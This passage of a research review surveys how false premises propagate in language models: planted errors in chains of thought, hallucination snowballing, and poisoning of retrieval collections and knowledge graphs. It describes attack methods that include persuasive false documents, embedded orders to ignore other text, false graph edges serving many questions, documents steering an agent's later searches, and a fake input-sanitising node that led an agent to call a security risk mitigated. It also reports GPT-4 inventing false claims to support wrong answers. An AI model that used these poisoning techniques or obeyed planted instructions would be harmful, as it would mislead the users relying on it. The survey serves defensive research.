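The models quickly learned to repeat the name in the premise. This works for the second kind of question, where that name is always the answer, but in the third kind it leads them to place the Eiffel Tower in Canada. With more finetuning, the models relied less on this shortcut. They had learned to use premises, but they never became good at ignoring irrelevant ones, even though a third of the training examples required it.

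A separate control task ruled out ordinary forgetting as the main cause. When finetuning only taught the models to write out intermediate steps, they reached 100% accuracy. Mixing hypothetical questions into the training from the start also brought accuracy close to 100% on all three kinds. In Yamin and colleagues' tests, commercial models more often made the opposite error, answering from stored facts when they should have followed the premise.

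### True facts that contradict the model

A correction in the prompt works the same way as a false premise, except that the model should accept it. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a test for this case, called TRACK, in *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation*. It has 1,500 questions, split equally among chains of Wikidata facts, programming tasks and mathematics. One question asks where the spouse of the current British prime minister was born. A model with older training data may start from Rishi Sunak, but the prime minister in September 2025 was Keir Starmer.

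The researchers first asked each model about every fact a question required, ten times over, and counted the fact as known if the right answer was the most common one. They then supplied the facts the model lacked and asked the full question. They used three measures:

- Answer pass is the share of final answers that are right. For programming tasks, the code has to pass its tests.
- Full knowledge entailment is the share of responses whose reasoning is faithful to every required fact.
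- Holistic pass is the share that meet both conditions.

The effect of supplying the facts varied widely between models. On the Wikidata questions, it raised the holistic pass rate of Qwen-3 1.7B from 4.5% to 83.6%, but that of Llama-3.2 11B, a much larger model, only from 12.5% to 13.1%. A false premise in the prompt might spread just as unevenly, since a model that lacks a fact has little basis for judging whether a supplied statement is true.

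Irrelevant facts greatly lowered some models' scores. The researchers pooled the missing facts from 10, 100 and then all 500 Wikidata questions, adding more facts about other subjects to each prompt. Qwen-3 1.7B's holistic pass rate fell from 83.6% to 59.3%, 46.7% and then 22.2%, while GPT-4.1-mini's stayed at about 70%. If false statements behave the same way, a falsehood in a long prompt would affect a small model less than a short test suggests, but surrounding it with other facts would not protect a stronger model.

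Masking also appeared in TRACK. Llama-3.2 11B answered 34.0% of the Wikidata questions correctly when it had the facts, but its holistic pass rate was only 13.1%, so in more than half of its correct answers the reasoning did not reflect all the required facts. Feng, Chen and colleagues give the example of a model that starts from a former president but still gets the right birthplace for the current president's spouse, because the two presidents' spouses were born in the same place. Some of these answers may have been sound, though, because model judges considered only 88.0% of the required facts strictly necessary.

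Responses that used the right facts could still be wrong. On the programming tasks, OpenAI's o4-mini used all the required facts in 76.7% of its responses, but only 40.4% also produced working code. The conflict with stored knowledge probably explains little of that gap, because GPT-4.1-mini's code passed its tests 48.0% of the time without the missing facts and 49.2% with them.

The researchers classify the first failure to use a required fact in a response as direct, and count every later one as error propagation. Averaged across models, direct failures made up 7.9% to 14.6% of outcomes, depending on question type, and propagated failures made up 7.6% to 32.2%. The second range is an upper limit on the failures caused by earlier ones, because a model can also miss a later fact for an unrelated reason.

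A model that accepted everything in its prompt would do well on TRACK and badly on the wrong equations, and Feng, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that high scorers could be easier to mislead. Llama-3.2 11B did poorly in both experiments. Wrong equations cut its accuracy by more than half, while correct intermediate steps barely changed its score on TRACK's mathematics questions (40.2% with them, 40.4% without). The two sets of questions differ, but the pattern makes sense because one wrong equation can ruin a calculation, while a correct one helps only if the model gets everything else right.

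## A false step inside the model's own reasoning

A model can also produce the false premise itself, by miscalculating or misremembering something partway through its chain of thought. If it writes that 3 boxes of 12 pencils hold 38 pencils, the 38 becomes input for the next step, and nothing in the text marks it as less reliable than the user's question. But the model still has the question, so it can redo the multiplication and get 36.

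Suppose the next step is to share the pencils among 4 children. The model can ignore the mistake and write that 36 pencils make 9 each, correct it ("Wait, 3 × 12 is 36"), or build on it and give each child 9.5 pencils. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) call these outcomes silent bypass, self-correction and error propagation. Ignoring the mistake gives the same answer as correcting it, but leaves the false line in place for anyone who later reads or reuses the reasoning.

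To find out which of these happens, researchers usually plant a mistake in a chain of thought by altering or inserting a step, then delete everything after it and let the model continue. This requires editing the model's reasoning, which the developers of closed models generally don't allow. Nearly all the evidence therefore comes from open models, mostly with 70 billion parameters or fewer.

### Snowballing errors

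Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 1,500 yes-or-no questions that are hard to answer without working through them first. The questions asked whether a number was prime, whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and whether a list of flights connected two cities. More than 95% of the time, each model answered "yes" or "no" before doing any of the work. ChatGPT was right 39.9% of the time and GPT-4 16.6%.

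The models then wrote false claims to support their wrong answers. For example, GPT-4 said that 9,677 was not prime because it equalled 13 × 745, which is 9,685. Asked in a new session, it correctly said that 13 was not a factor of 9,677. ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims when asked about them separately, and GPT-4 rejected 87%. These figures may somewhat overstate how well the models recognized their errors, because the right reply to a question such as "Is 10,733 divisible by 3?" was nearly always no. Still, they suggest that many of the errors came from the answer the model had already given, not from missing knowledge.

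Asking the models to think step by step removed most of the wrong answers. They got none of the senator questions wrong, at most 10% of the prime number questions and at most 30% of the flight questions. But when GPT-4 still got a question wrong, its reasoning contained a snowballed error about 95% of the time. In one answer, ChatGPT listed three flights from a city that had only two, then chose the one that didn't exist.

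Also in 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut short or corrupted models' chains of thought. *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) reports that they found this could lower accuracy, which suggests that at least some of the written steps affect the answer.

Zhang and colleagues suggested training models on examples in which a wrong solution is followed by an admission of the mistake and then a correct solution. Reasoning models now often backtrack this way without being asked.

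### A false fact in a correct chain

The largest test of whether this backtracking works is by von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*. They used nine open reasoning models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, and kept only problems that every model had solved: 600 in mathematics, 231 in science and 326 in logic. They cut each model's own correct reasoning at five points, from 10% to 90% of its length, and applied one of seven interventions:

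- a correct next step written by another model
- a paraphrase of all the reasoning so far
- random characters scattered through the last step
- a paragraph from Wikipedia
- a wrong next step
- an invented mathematical fact
- the opening of a chain of thought about something else.

Each model then continued its altered chain eight times. In one problem, putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number gives 12 less than nine times the original number, and the task is to find the original. The invented fact was that nine times any two-digit number is 10 less than the number with a 5 in front. A 14-billion-parameter model wrote, "Wait, no, that's not quite right", and returned to the equation in the problem.

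The table gives mean scores on the mathematics problems, where 1 means complete recovery. The first column of scores is a control in which the inserted step was true.

| Model | Correct step, inserted at 10% | False fact at 10% | False fact at 50% | False fact at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.851 | 0.829 | 0.885 | 0.937 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.974 | 0.984 | 0.980 | 0.989 |
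| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.933 | 0.945 | 0.970 | 0.991 |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 0.993 | 0.991 | 0.995 | 0.998 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.994 | 0.997 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus (14B) | 0.919 | 0.933 | 0.941 | 0.943 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.988 | 0.986 | 0.993 | 0.995 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.994 | 0.996 | 0.992 | 0.983 |
| EXAONE-Deep-32B | 0.996 | 0.993 | 0.997 | 0.998 |

Seven of the nine models scored at least 0.945 wherever the false fact appeared. Inserting a false fact 10% of the way through the reasoning lowered scores barely more than inserting a true step there, and three models scored slightly higher with the false fact, by a point or more. Even the smallest model scored only about two points lower with the false fact than with the true step.

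Von Recum and colleagues report that interventions generally did more harm the earlier they came, and the scores for false facts mostly fit that pattern. But true steps show it too. The smallest model scored 0.851 after a true step at 10% and 0.962 after one at 90%, a rise as large as the one for false facts. The more likely explanation is that a model restarted near the beginning has more work left, and so more chances to make new errors.

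Repeated errors hurt weaker models more. On the logic problems, the researchers inserted up to five wrong steps, with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning between them. As the number of wrong steps rose from one to five, accuracy fell from 63.4% to 45.6% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 94.2% to 84.9% for the 7-billion-parameter model, but only from 99.8% to 99.1% for QwQ-32B.

### Doubt and the word "wait"

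Right after an intervention, models often wrote phrases of doubt such as "Wait, no" or "Let me check". A classifier marked 15.3% of sentences in undisturbed reasoning as expressing doubt. This share rose sharply after most interventions, especially false or irrelevant ones, and returned to normal within about five sentences. Doubt was slightly more common in chains that reached the right answer.

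Paraphrasing had the opposite effect. The paraphrases kept the content but removed most of the hedging, and the models then continued in the same confident style, with doubt in only 7.6% of sentences. A paraphrase at the 10% point cut R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's score to 0.813, far below its 0.990 after a false fact. The two 32-billion-parameter models, QwQ and EXAONE, were almost unaffected. Loss of doubt may not be the only cause of the drop, since a checker found that 7% of the mathematics paraphrases had changed the reasoning.

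To test the effect of doubt directly, von Recum and colleagues added the word "Wait" after each intervention on the logic problems. At the 10% point, this raised recovery from an unrelated opening by 20.5 percentage points, but recovery from a false fact by only 1.1. Models had little room to improve on false facts, so the test gives little evidence of how much the word would help a model that fails to notice one. It does show that "Wait" can bring a model back to the question after a digression.

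Recovery also made the reasoning longer. After a false fact, seven of the nine models wrote 11% to 22% more than in their original chains, and the smallest wrote 66% more. Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus wrote almost five times as much, but it did so even after a correct step, so its increase has little to do with the false fact. It also raises the average increase across models, which ranged from 45% for false facts at the 10% point to 83% for those at the 70% point. Irrelevant text lengthened the reasoning more. A Wikipedia paragraph added at least 53% in every model, and 665% in the smallest.

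### Two studies that found poor recovery

In 2025, two teams had reached much more pessimistic conclusions with some of the same models. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues placed reasoning from other runs at the very start of a model's thinking. Two of the four kinds of reasoning they inserted contained something like a false premise. "Incorrect thoughts" were attempts by a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had ended in a wrong answer. "Misdirecting thoughts" were solutions to a slightly different question, such as finding p(6) for a polynomial when the user had asked for p(8).

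Both kinds greatly reduced accuracy at full length. Adding "But wait, let me think again" to the end raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points, but the models reached at most about half their normal accuracy. Telling them to look for mistakes made almost no difference.

The other two kinds were empty rambling and thoughts about an irrelevant question. Large models identified irrelevant thoughts almost perfectly when asked, but often continued such thoughts when they appeared in the models' own reasoning. For short irrelevant thoughts, the smallest model in one family did 1.3 times as well as the largest. Yang and colleagues read 30 failures by the 70-billion-parameter model. In 29, the model reconsidered at least once, but only to check details of the irrelevant question.

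In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied the first reasoning step, which they defined as everything before the model first wrote "Alternatively". This step can run to more than a thousand tokens. They had R1-Distill-Qwen-7B answer competition problems from the first step alone, then compared that answer with the one it gave after its full reasoning. When the early answer was wrong, final accuracy was 40% lower on average.

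This is a correlation, and some of it probably reflects difficulty, since a hard problem makes both answers more likely to be wrong. The gap persisted, though, when the researchers grouped problems by difficulty. A wrong early answer does not necessarily mean that the first step contained a mistake, because the model may not have got far enough. The first step is still a useful predictor. When another model scored the first 512 tokens of each of 64 attempts and only the 16 highest-scoring attempts continued, accuracy held steady with less than 30% of the original computation.

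Liao and colleagues also planted errors. They took a model's correct conclusion, removed the sentences that announced the answer, changed any remaining mention of it by 1 or 10, and used the result as the first step in its reasoning. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B then got 28.5% of the problems right, compared with 94.8% when they left the number unchanged. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 37.0% and 71.4%.

They found much smaller effects with naturally occurring mistakes. Their benchmark, LaBoR, has 53 problems, each paired with a flawed first step. Two R1-Distill models had both failed to reach the right answer when starting from that step. Of the eight models they tested on the benchmark, seven lost between 3.7 and 11.4 points, or about two to six problems, and the largest, Qwen3-235B, lost none.

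### Why the results disagree

| Experiment | Inserted text | Position | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Recum and colleagues | One false fact | 10% to 90% of the way through the model's own correct reasoning | Scores of 0.83 to 1.00 |
| Yang and colleagues | A complete wrong solution | Start | At most about half of normal accuracy, even with "But wait" |
| Liao and colleagues, altered conclusion | The model's own conclusion with the answer changed | Start | 94.8% to 28.5%, and 71.4% to 37.0% |
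| Liao and colleagues, LaBoR | A long, flawed first step from a 7B model | Start | Up to 11.4 points lower |

Model size can't explain the disagreement, because the first two experiments shared several models, including EXAONE-Deep-32B. For that model, the two experiments' results on irrelevant text agree. In von Recum and colleagues' experiment, EXAONE scored 0.993 after an early false fact but 0.487 after a single sentence that opened an unrelated chain of thought.

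Von Recum and colleagues attribute the difference partly to Yang's team using reasoning that the tested model had not written. But von Recum's other results suggest that the author of the reasoning matters little and that recovery depends almost entirely on which model continues it. When QwQ-32B continued altered chains begun by the 1.5-billion-parameter model, it recovered 97.1% of the time, compared with 99.3% in its own chains. The small model recovered 67.1% of the time in QwQ's chains and 65.3% in its own.

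The amount of sound reasoning around the error probably matters more. A model that encounters one false sentence after a correct start can return to its own correct statement of the problem. If it instead begins with a complete wrong solution, it has only the user's question to return to, and the solution already looks finished. The earlier section on how far errors travel explains why a model needs this redundancy to repair an error.

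The problems also differed in difficulty. All nine models in the 2026 experiment had already solved every problem used in it, whereas even the best model scored only 47.2% on the competition problems in LaBoR. None of these studies varied the amount of false text, its position and the problem's difficulty separately, so nobody can say how much each contributes.

### When the written steps matter

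Jia and Mu tested how difficulty affected three open models. They altered one step a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through reasoning chains that had led to a correct answer. On school mathematics (GSM8K), they changed a number or an operator. On multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU) and harder reasoning tasks (BBH), they inserted statements such as a confident wrong answer or a misleading analogy. The table shows how often each model followed the bad step to a wrong answer, with its normal accuracy in brackets.

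| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% (86.5%) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 40.9% (57.9%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

For Gemma and Llama, errors spread more on tasks that were harder for the model. This makes sense because a model that can easily solve a problem from the question doesn't need the altered step. On a hard problem, it relies on the numbers it has written down, so it uses the false one and is less likely to detect the error.

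Different tasks called for different kinds of error, so the researchers also compared results for the same kind of error across tasks. Changed numbers led Gemma to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K and 64.5% on a BBH task that involves long arithmetic expressions. The size of the change made little difference. Within MMLU, where the format is always the same, the rate ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for questions about global facts.

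Jia and Mu attribute 98.8% of the variation their statistical model explains to difficulty, and only 0.8% to the type of error. These figures probably overstate the importance of difficulty, since on the long arithmetic task, false statements in words misled Gemma only 18.6% of the time, 45.9 percentage points less often than changed numbers did. Accuracy doesn't fully predict how often a model follows a bad step either. Gemma's accuracy on BBH was close to Llama's on GSM8K, but Gemma followed the bad step more than three times as often.

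The reasoning-trained R1-Distill model followed bad steps much less than the other two, even though its normal accuracy was often lower. This fits the high recovery rates in the experiment with nine reasoning models. But the researchers altered steps that R1-Distill wrote after its main thinking had ended, and kept only its longer answers, so its figures aren't directly comparable with the others.

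The error's position mattered here as well. Across Gemma's results, 33.5% of errors a quarter of the way through the chain led to wrong answers, compared with 27.4% halfway through and 22.5% at three-quarters. Chains with more steps left were generally more vulnerable, which explains part of this trend but not all.

The split between ignoring and correcting an error is much less certain than the rate of following it. A model labelled the results, and the share of non-following cases it classed as ignoring ranged from 4.0% to 89.2% across four sets of instructions. The rates of following did not change, but human annotators found that the study had overcounted following on BBH. In a random sample, they put the rate at 24% on BBH (the study's figure was 44%), 15% on MMLU and zero on GSM8K. The tasks stayed in the same order, but the gaps between them were smaller.

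### The answer-line objection

Garcia argues that many experiments of this kind measure whether a model copies a stated answer, rather than whether it uses its reasoning. Worked solutions in GSM8K end with a line such as "The answer is 24". If a model fails when the last third of a solution is corrupted, it may simply have copied the corrupted answer.

Garcia tested this by removing the answer line. When Qwen 2.5-3B read complete solutions, corrupting the last third cut its accuracy by 76 points. When only the answer line had been removed, the same corruption cut accuracy by 4 points.

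A second experiment combined right or wrong reasoning with a right or wrong answer line. The 3-billion-parameter model was correct 95% of the time when wrong reasoning was followed by a right answer line, but only 40% of the time when right reasoning was followed by a wrong one. The newer Qwen3-8B scored similarly, at 98.7% and 35.3%.

Most small models followed a wrong answer line even when every step before it was correct, but the tendency faded with size:

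| Model | Followed the wrong answer line |
|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-3B | 63% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 98% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 98% |
| Qwen3-8B | 73% |
| Qwen3-14B | 48% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 30% |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 1% |

Part of the fall occurs because the test used a more strongly worded answer line for several of the smaller models. With the weaker wording, Qwen 2.5-7B followed the line 59% of the time, still far above the 1% for the 32-billion-parameter version.

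The position of the line mattered as much as its content. When Garcia moved the wrong answer to a header before the question, Qwen 2.5-7B followed it only 2% of the time. The source of the reasoning again made little difference. When a wrong answer line came at the end of solutions the 3-billion-parameter model had written itself, the model followed it 69% of the time.

The same model still needed the steps to reach an answer. When Garcia stopped it after its first step and asked for an answer, it could give fewer than 4% of the answers it eventually got right, and its accuracy rose as it wrote more. But once an answer was on the page, the model mostly copied that answer.

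### Which findings hold up

The objection is most damaging to the experiment in which Liao's team altered the answer inside the model's own conclusion. The team had removed the sentences that announced the answer, but the number they changed was still the answer, and copying is common in models the size of the two they tested. The large drops may therefore show little about errors in intermediate steps.

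The possibility that models copy a wrong answer also weakens the results from complete wrong solutions. The published examples of incorrect and misdirecting thoughts both end with a boxed wrong answer. When Yang and colleagues kept only the first 10% of a misdirecting thought, which leaves out the ending, accuracy fell less. But copying may not explain the whole effect, because their 32- and 70-billion-parameter models also recovered poorly, while Garcia's 32-billion-parameter model almost never copied a wrong answer, though it was not a reasoning model and had easier problems. Short irrelevant thoughts contain no answer to copy, so this problem doesn't affect their results, but those results concern distraction more than false premises.

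Snowballing looks like the same effect, but with the answer at the start of the text. GPT-4 began its reply about 9,677 with "no", and the false multiplication followed from that answer. The 2023 results are therefore good evidence that a stated answer can produce false reasoning, but weaker evidence that a false intermediate step produces a false answer, as in the example of the nonexistent flight.

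The high recovery rates in von Recum and colleagues' experiment are most reliable as evidence of error correction when the false fact is inserted 10% of the way through the reasoning, because few models will have reached an answer by then. By 90%, a model may already have written the right answer and be checking it, so it could recover by copying that answer without dealing with the false fact.

Jia and Mu's central comparison is fairly sound. Some of their inserted statements give a wrong answer outright, but in the arithmetic comparison they changed numbers within a step and left the model to finish the calculation. The gap between 3.9% on easy problems and 64.5% on long arithmetic is the clearest evidence here that a false intermediate value can carry through to the answer. This result comes from a 9-billion-parameter model without reasoning training, and nobody has yet repeated the comparison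 on a large reasoning model.

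## A false document or graph entry in a retrieval system

A model often has less to check a false page against than a miscalculation, because it can redo a sum from the user's question but searched for the page to find information it lacked. A retriever program selects the documents that best match the question, often the top five. A false document does harm only if the retriever selects it and the model accepts it over the other documents and what it learned in training.

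### How a false answer redirects the next search

A single search often can't answer a multi-hop question, because the question doesn't name everything the system has to look up. Suppose a user asks who was US president in the year Messi's club was founded. An agent can't look up the founding year until it knows the club, so it searches three times and builds each search on the previous answer. The table shows what happens if the first search returns a false page.

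| Search | With a true first page | With a false first page |
|---|---|---|
| Messi's club | Inter Miami | Liverpool |
| Founding year of that club | 2018 | 1892 |
| US president in that year | Donald Trump | Benjamin Harrison |

Only the first page is false. Liverpool was founded in 1892, and Harrison was president that year. A reader who checks the last two sources will find that they support what the agent took from them, and comparing more sources about Harrison won't reveal the error, because they all agree.

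The false answer also leads the agent away from the evidence that could correct it. Other pages about Messi would contradict the claim about Liverpool, but a history of the club is unlikely to mention him. After the first search, the agent's best chance of correcting the error is to use its parametric knowledge or look up Messi's club again.

In poisoning experiments, researchers add false documents to a collection. These documents usually state the wrong final answer, so a model that repeats it has accepted the false premise but inferred nothing from it. A high success rate in these cases doesn't measure how far a false premise spreads through multi-step reasoning.

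### One false document on multi-hop questions

Anyone can publish a web page or edit Wikipedia, so security researchers want to know how much damage one added document can do. *One Shot Dominance* (2025) tests this with 100 questions from each of three sets. HotpotQA questions need facts from more than one place, while MS-MARCO and Natural Questions usually need only one. The researchers added one false document per question and counted the attack as successful when the model's answer contained the planted false answer.

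| Model | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 90% | 74% | 74% |
| GPT-4 | 86% | 84% | 75% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 84% | 81% |
| Llama 3 8B | 85% | 79% | 76% |
| Llama 3 70B | 86% | 85% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 87% | 83% | 80% |
| Average | 87.0% | 81.5% | 77.8% |

The HotpotQA questions each require several facts, but this did not protect them from false documents. The paper attributes this to the true evidence being scattered over several documents that each match part of the question, while the false document covers all of it. The retriever placed the false document in the top five for 98% of HotpotQA questions.

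Correct documents protected models better against crude falsehoods than against persuasive ones. The researchers took 118 HotpotQA questions that GPT-3.5 could answer without any documents, then replaced the right answers in genuine documents with wrong ones. When half the documents were correct, three GPT models gave the wrong answer 32.2% of the time on average. When three-quarters were correct, that fell to 9.0%. But when the researchers made the false documents look more credible, those error rates rose to 60.9% and 45.3%. An accidental error on one page is therefore much less likely to mislead a model that also retrieves correct pages than a deliberately persuasive falsehood is.

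Three rounds of related discussion before the question also reduced the attack's success rate against GPT-3.5 on HotpotQA from 90% to 61%, perhaps because the discussion contained support for the right answer.

The newest single-document results, from September 2026, are similar. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four small models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, again on 100 questions from each set. Its false documents succeeded on 74% to 80% of HotpotQA questions, 86% to 91% of Natural Questions and 61% to 63% of MS-MARCO questions.

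These figures come from very small collections. For HotpotQA, the researchers indexed 200 genuine passages out of more than 5 million and added 100 false documents, so a third of the collection was false. For Natural Questions, nearly half was false. The MS-MARCO collection had 9,139 genuine passages, and the retriever returned a false document for only 66% of questions. Since the models gave the planted answer to at least 61% of questions, they seem to have accepted it almost every time they saw it.

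The results also varied between runs. Llama 3 8B gave the planted answer to 88% of questions in the Natural Questions dataset in the main experiment, but to 71% in another run with the same listed settings. This 17-point gap is larger than Lu and colleagues' lead over the best rival method, which ranged from 0 to 11 points, so their results don't establish that false documents have become more effective since 2025.

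### Reasoning models and false arguments

A model that reasons before answering can compare documents and question their claims. Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Poisoning Attacks against R1-based Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, tested whether this helps. On 100 MS-MARCO questions, they compared Qwen2.5-7B with a reasoning model of the same size, distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

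| Content of the false document | Qwen2.5-7B | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence giving the wrong answer | 32% | 24% |
| An order to ignore other text and give the wrong answer | 65% | 32% |
| A passage supporting the wrong answer | 58% | 51% |
| A step-by-step argument for the wrong answer | 56% | 61% |

The reasoning model was much better than the standard model at ignoring orders. Their other differences were five to eight points, which could easily be chance with 100 questions. The pattern within each column is clearer. Both models accepted a developed argument for the wrong answer far more often than a bare statement of it.

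Song and colleagues suggest that a reasoning model may mistake such an argument for its own earlier reasoning. They did not test this directly, but the explanation fits the experiments in which models recovered from one false sentence in their reasoning but did much worse after a complete wrong solution. Larger reasoning models resisted every kind of false document better.

The attack's success also depends on the retriever. The argument reached the reasoning model for 89% of questions, and the model gave the planted answer in 68.5% of those cases, so the overall success rate was the 61% shown in the table. A model that accepted every false document would still look fairly safe if the retriever rarely found one.

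### Agents that search more than once

An agent that keeps searching has more chances to find a contradiction, but a falsehood can also redirect more of its searches. *KidnapRAG* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested both possibilities with four models of 32 to 70 billion parameters on three sets of multi-hop questions. PoisonedRAG, an established attack that supplies text supporting the attacker's answer, produced that answer in 0% to 10% of cases.

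The low figures overstate the agents' resistance. The planted answer was a harmful response, which a model has more reason to reject than a plausible wrong name. The agents also often gave some other wrong answer, which the attack's success rate doesn't count. With Qwen2.5-32B on HotpotQA, PoisonedRAG produced the planted answer only 8% of the time but cut accuracy from 68% to 44%.

Choi and colleagues then used documents that steered the agents' later searches towards more planted documents. Agents built on reasoning models gave the planted answer in 23% to 57% of cases, compared with 39% to 78% for the others, but the two groups also used different search programs.

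The experiment shows that controlling an agent's next search can be far more effective than giving it one false answer. But the attackers also supplied the later documents, so the experiment doesn't show how often a single falsehood leads an agent to genuine pages about the wrong subject, as in the Harrison example.

### How one false edge serves many questions

Some systems search a knowledge graph, either alone or alongside a collection of text. The graph stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object, with each relation forming an edge between two nodes. To answer a multi-hop question, the system starts at a node named in the question and follows edges from there. People maintain some graphs, such as Wikidata, by hand, while language models extract others from documents.

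A single false graph edge linking Messi to Liverpool as his club can affect every question that depends on his club, including questions about its league, stadium and city. An attacker doesn't need to add a separate falsehood for each one.

*RAG Safety* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which a system followed a false edge and then a true one. The question was which language people speak in the place that appointed Michelle Bachelet, a former president of Chile, to a government post. Before the attack, the system went from Bachelet to Chile to Spanish. After the attack planted false edges in the graph, one of the system's paths went from Bachelet to Germany, which was false, and then from Germany to German, which was true. The system answered Italian, German, French and Spanish. Other planted edges connected Chile directly to all three wrong languages, so the detour through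 Germany may not be why the answer included German.

### Retrieval or the model?

Zhao and colleagues tested four systems on two sets of questions, WebQSP and CWQ. For each question, they added at most 20 false triples to a graph that held about 4,200 on average. The worst affected system, RoG, gave exactly the right set of answers to 45.8% of WebQSP questions before the attack and 8.9% after it. The other three systems lost between 15% and 46% of their exact matches.

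Exact match is a strict measure, because nearly half the WebQSP questions have several right answers and one wrong addition makes the whole response count as wrong. RoG still included at least one right answer for 75.6% of questions, down from 85.9%. The planted answers often appeared alongside the true ones instead of replacing them, as in the Bachelet example.

Zhao and colleagues looked at two of the systems in more detail to find where the defence failed. For more than 90% of questions, retrieval let through at least one false triple that led to a planted answer. The model was more selective. In one system, SubgraphRAG, it output a planted answer for only about half of the CWQ questions where planted answers had got through retrieval. The researchers conclude that retrieval is the main weakness. One would expect this of a program that selects entries for relevance, since a false statement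 about Bachelet's nationality is as relevant as a true one.

Raising the number of triples for each wrong answer generally strengthened the attack up to four, but further increases made little difference. Whether the triples completed a path to a wrong answer mattered more than how many there were. Adding 20 random false triples about the subject of each question reduced RoG's exact-match score only to 40.9%, compared with 8.9% when the triples completed such a path.

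### When building a graph filters out falsehoods

Systems that extract a graph from text can resist ordinary false documents better than plain retrieval does. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GraphRAG under Fire*, tested the PoisonedRAG attack on MuSiQue, a set of multi-hop questions. The attack succeeded on 88.4% of questions with plain retrieval and 57.6% with GraphRAG, a system that builds a graph and summarises groups of connected nodes. The language model may leave out an isolated false claim when it extracts the graph. If the claim gets in, it has few connections, and GraphRAG favours well-connected nodes.

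The researchers then planted false relations that several questions shared. For example, advice on detecting the computer worm Stuxnet and advice on stopping it both depend on which technique it uses to infect a machine, so one false entry about that technique can make both answers wrong. Each planted relation was shared by an average of 2.3 to 3.4 of the chosen questions, and the attack succeeded on 76% to 96% of questions, depending on the subject. Much of this success came from additional false entries that supported the main one, but the gain levelled off at about five. Zhao and colleagues found a similar levelling off at four.

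In *KEPo*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a newer attack on several graph systems. Two of these systems offer both local search, which looks for nodes and edges close to the question, and global search, which ranks larger parts of the graph by their overall relevance. The table gives success rates for attacks on one question at a time.

| System | Average over three question sets | MuSiQue only |
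|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | 79.8% | 85.2% |
| GraphRAG, local search | 72.2% | 83.2% |
| GraphRAG, global search | 31.7% | 10.3% |
| LightRAG, local search | 65.3% | 75.1% |
| LightRAG, global search | 50.3% | 57.8% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 61.7% | 72.5% |

Chen and colleagues ran Liang's attack against GraphRAG on MuSiQue questions, and it succeeded on 80.2% of them with local search but only 6.7% with global search. A single planted story can dominate the few nodes closest to a question, which local search relies on, but it has little effect on the summaries of large groups that global search uses. Global search isn't a general remedy, though, because it suits broad questions better than questions about a particular fact.

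### Sound conclusions from a false graph

*Oracle Poisoning* (Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring inference. It uses a company's knowledge graph of its own software, which AI agents query to answer questions about the code. The graph has about 42 million nodes and shows, for example, which functions call which others.

In one test, the researchers added three nodes to the graph describing a path from a web request to a database, including a function that removed malicious input. The code contained no such function. Before the change, the agent said it could not confirm that anything checked the input. Afterwards, it followed the path, found the supposed safeguard and concluded that the risk of an attack on the database "appears to be mitigated". The agent inferred this conclusion, which was not in the graph.

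The researchers let the agent search the company's task records, which contained no sign of the function. The agent reasoned that not every change appears there and kept its conclusion.

Nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google accepted false security claims in all 269 valid trials with directed questions. With open-ended prompts, the rate was between 3% and 55%, so the perfect score depended as much on the questions as on the models. GPT-5.1 never accepted the false data when it appeared as text in the prompt but always accepted it when a query tool returned it. Tests that paste a false document into the prompt could therefore underestimate a model's vulnerability.

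Giving agents a second source to compare with the graph reduced acceptance to between 0% and 25%, while a warning in their standing instructions had no effect.

### Targeted questions and the rest

Attack success rates cover only the questions that researchers chose in advance. Poisoning studies rarely test whether the same falsehood also changes the answers to other questions that depend on it.

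Liang and colleagues tested a random sample of questions they had not targeted and found every answer unaffected. This is good evidence that the attack leaves unrelated answers alone, but it shows little about how many dependent questions the attack affects, because a random question is unlikely to depend on the planted relation. Measuring that would require untargeted questions that do depend on it, such as which other malware shares Stuxnet's technique. The figure of 2.3 to 3.4 questions per relation doesn't measure it either, because it counts only dependent questions on the attackers' own list, and the graph may support many more.

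Some attacks target a wider range of questions but don't measure how far the effects of one false entry spread. *MIRAGE* (2025) doesn't assume that an attacker knows exactly what users will ask, and aims false documents at a range of likely searches. Wen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs*, cut a graph system's accuracy from 95% to 50% by changing 60 of the 134,072 words in its source text. The damage was broad, but it came from breaking the links between different mentions of the same person or thing, not from a single false fact whose consequences could be traced.

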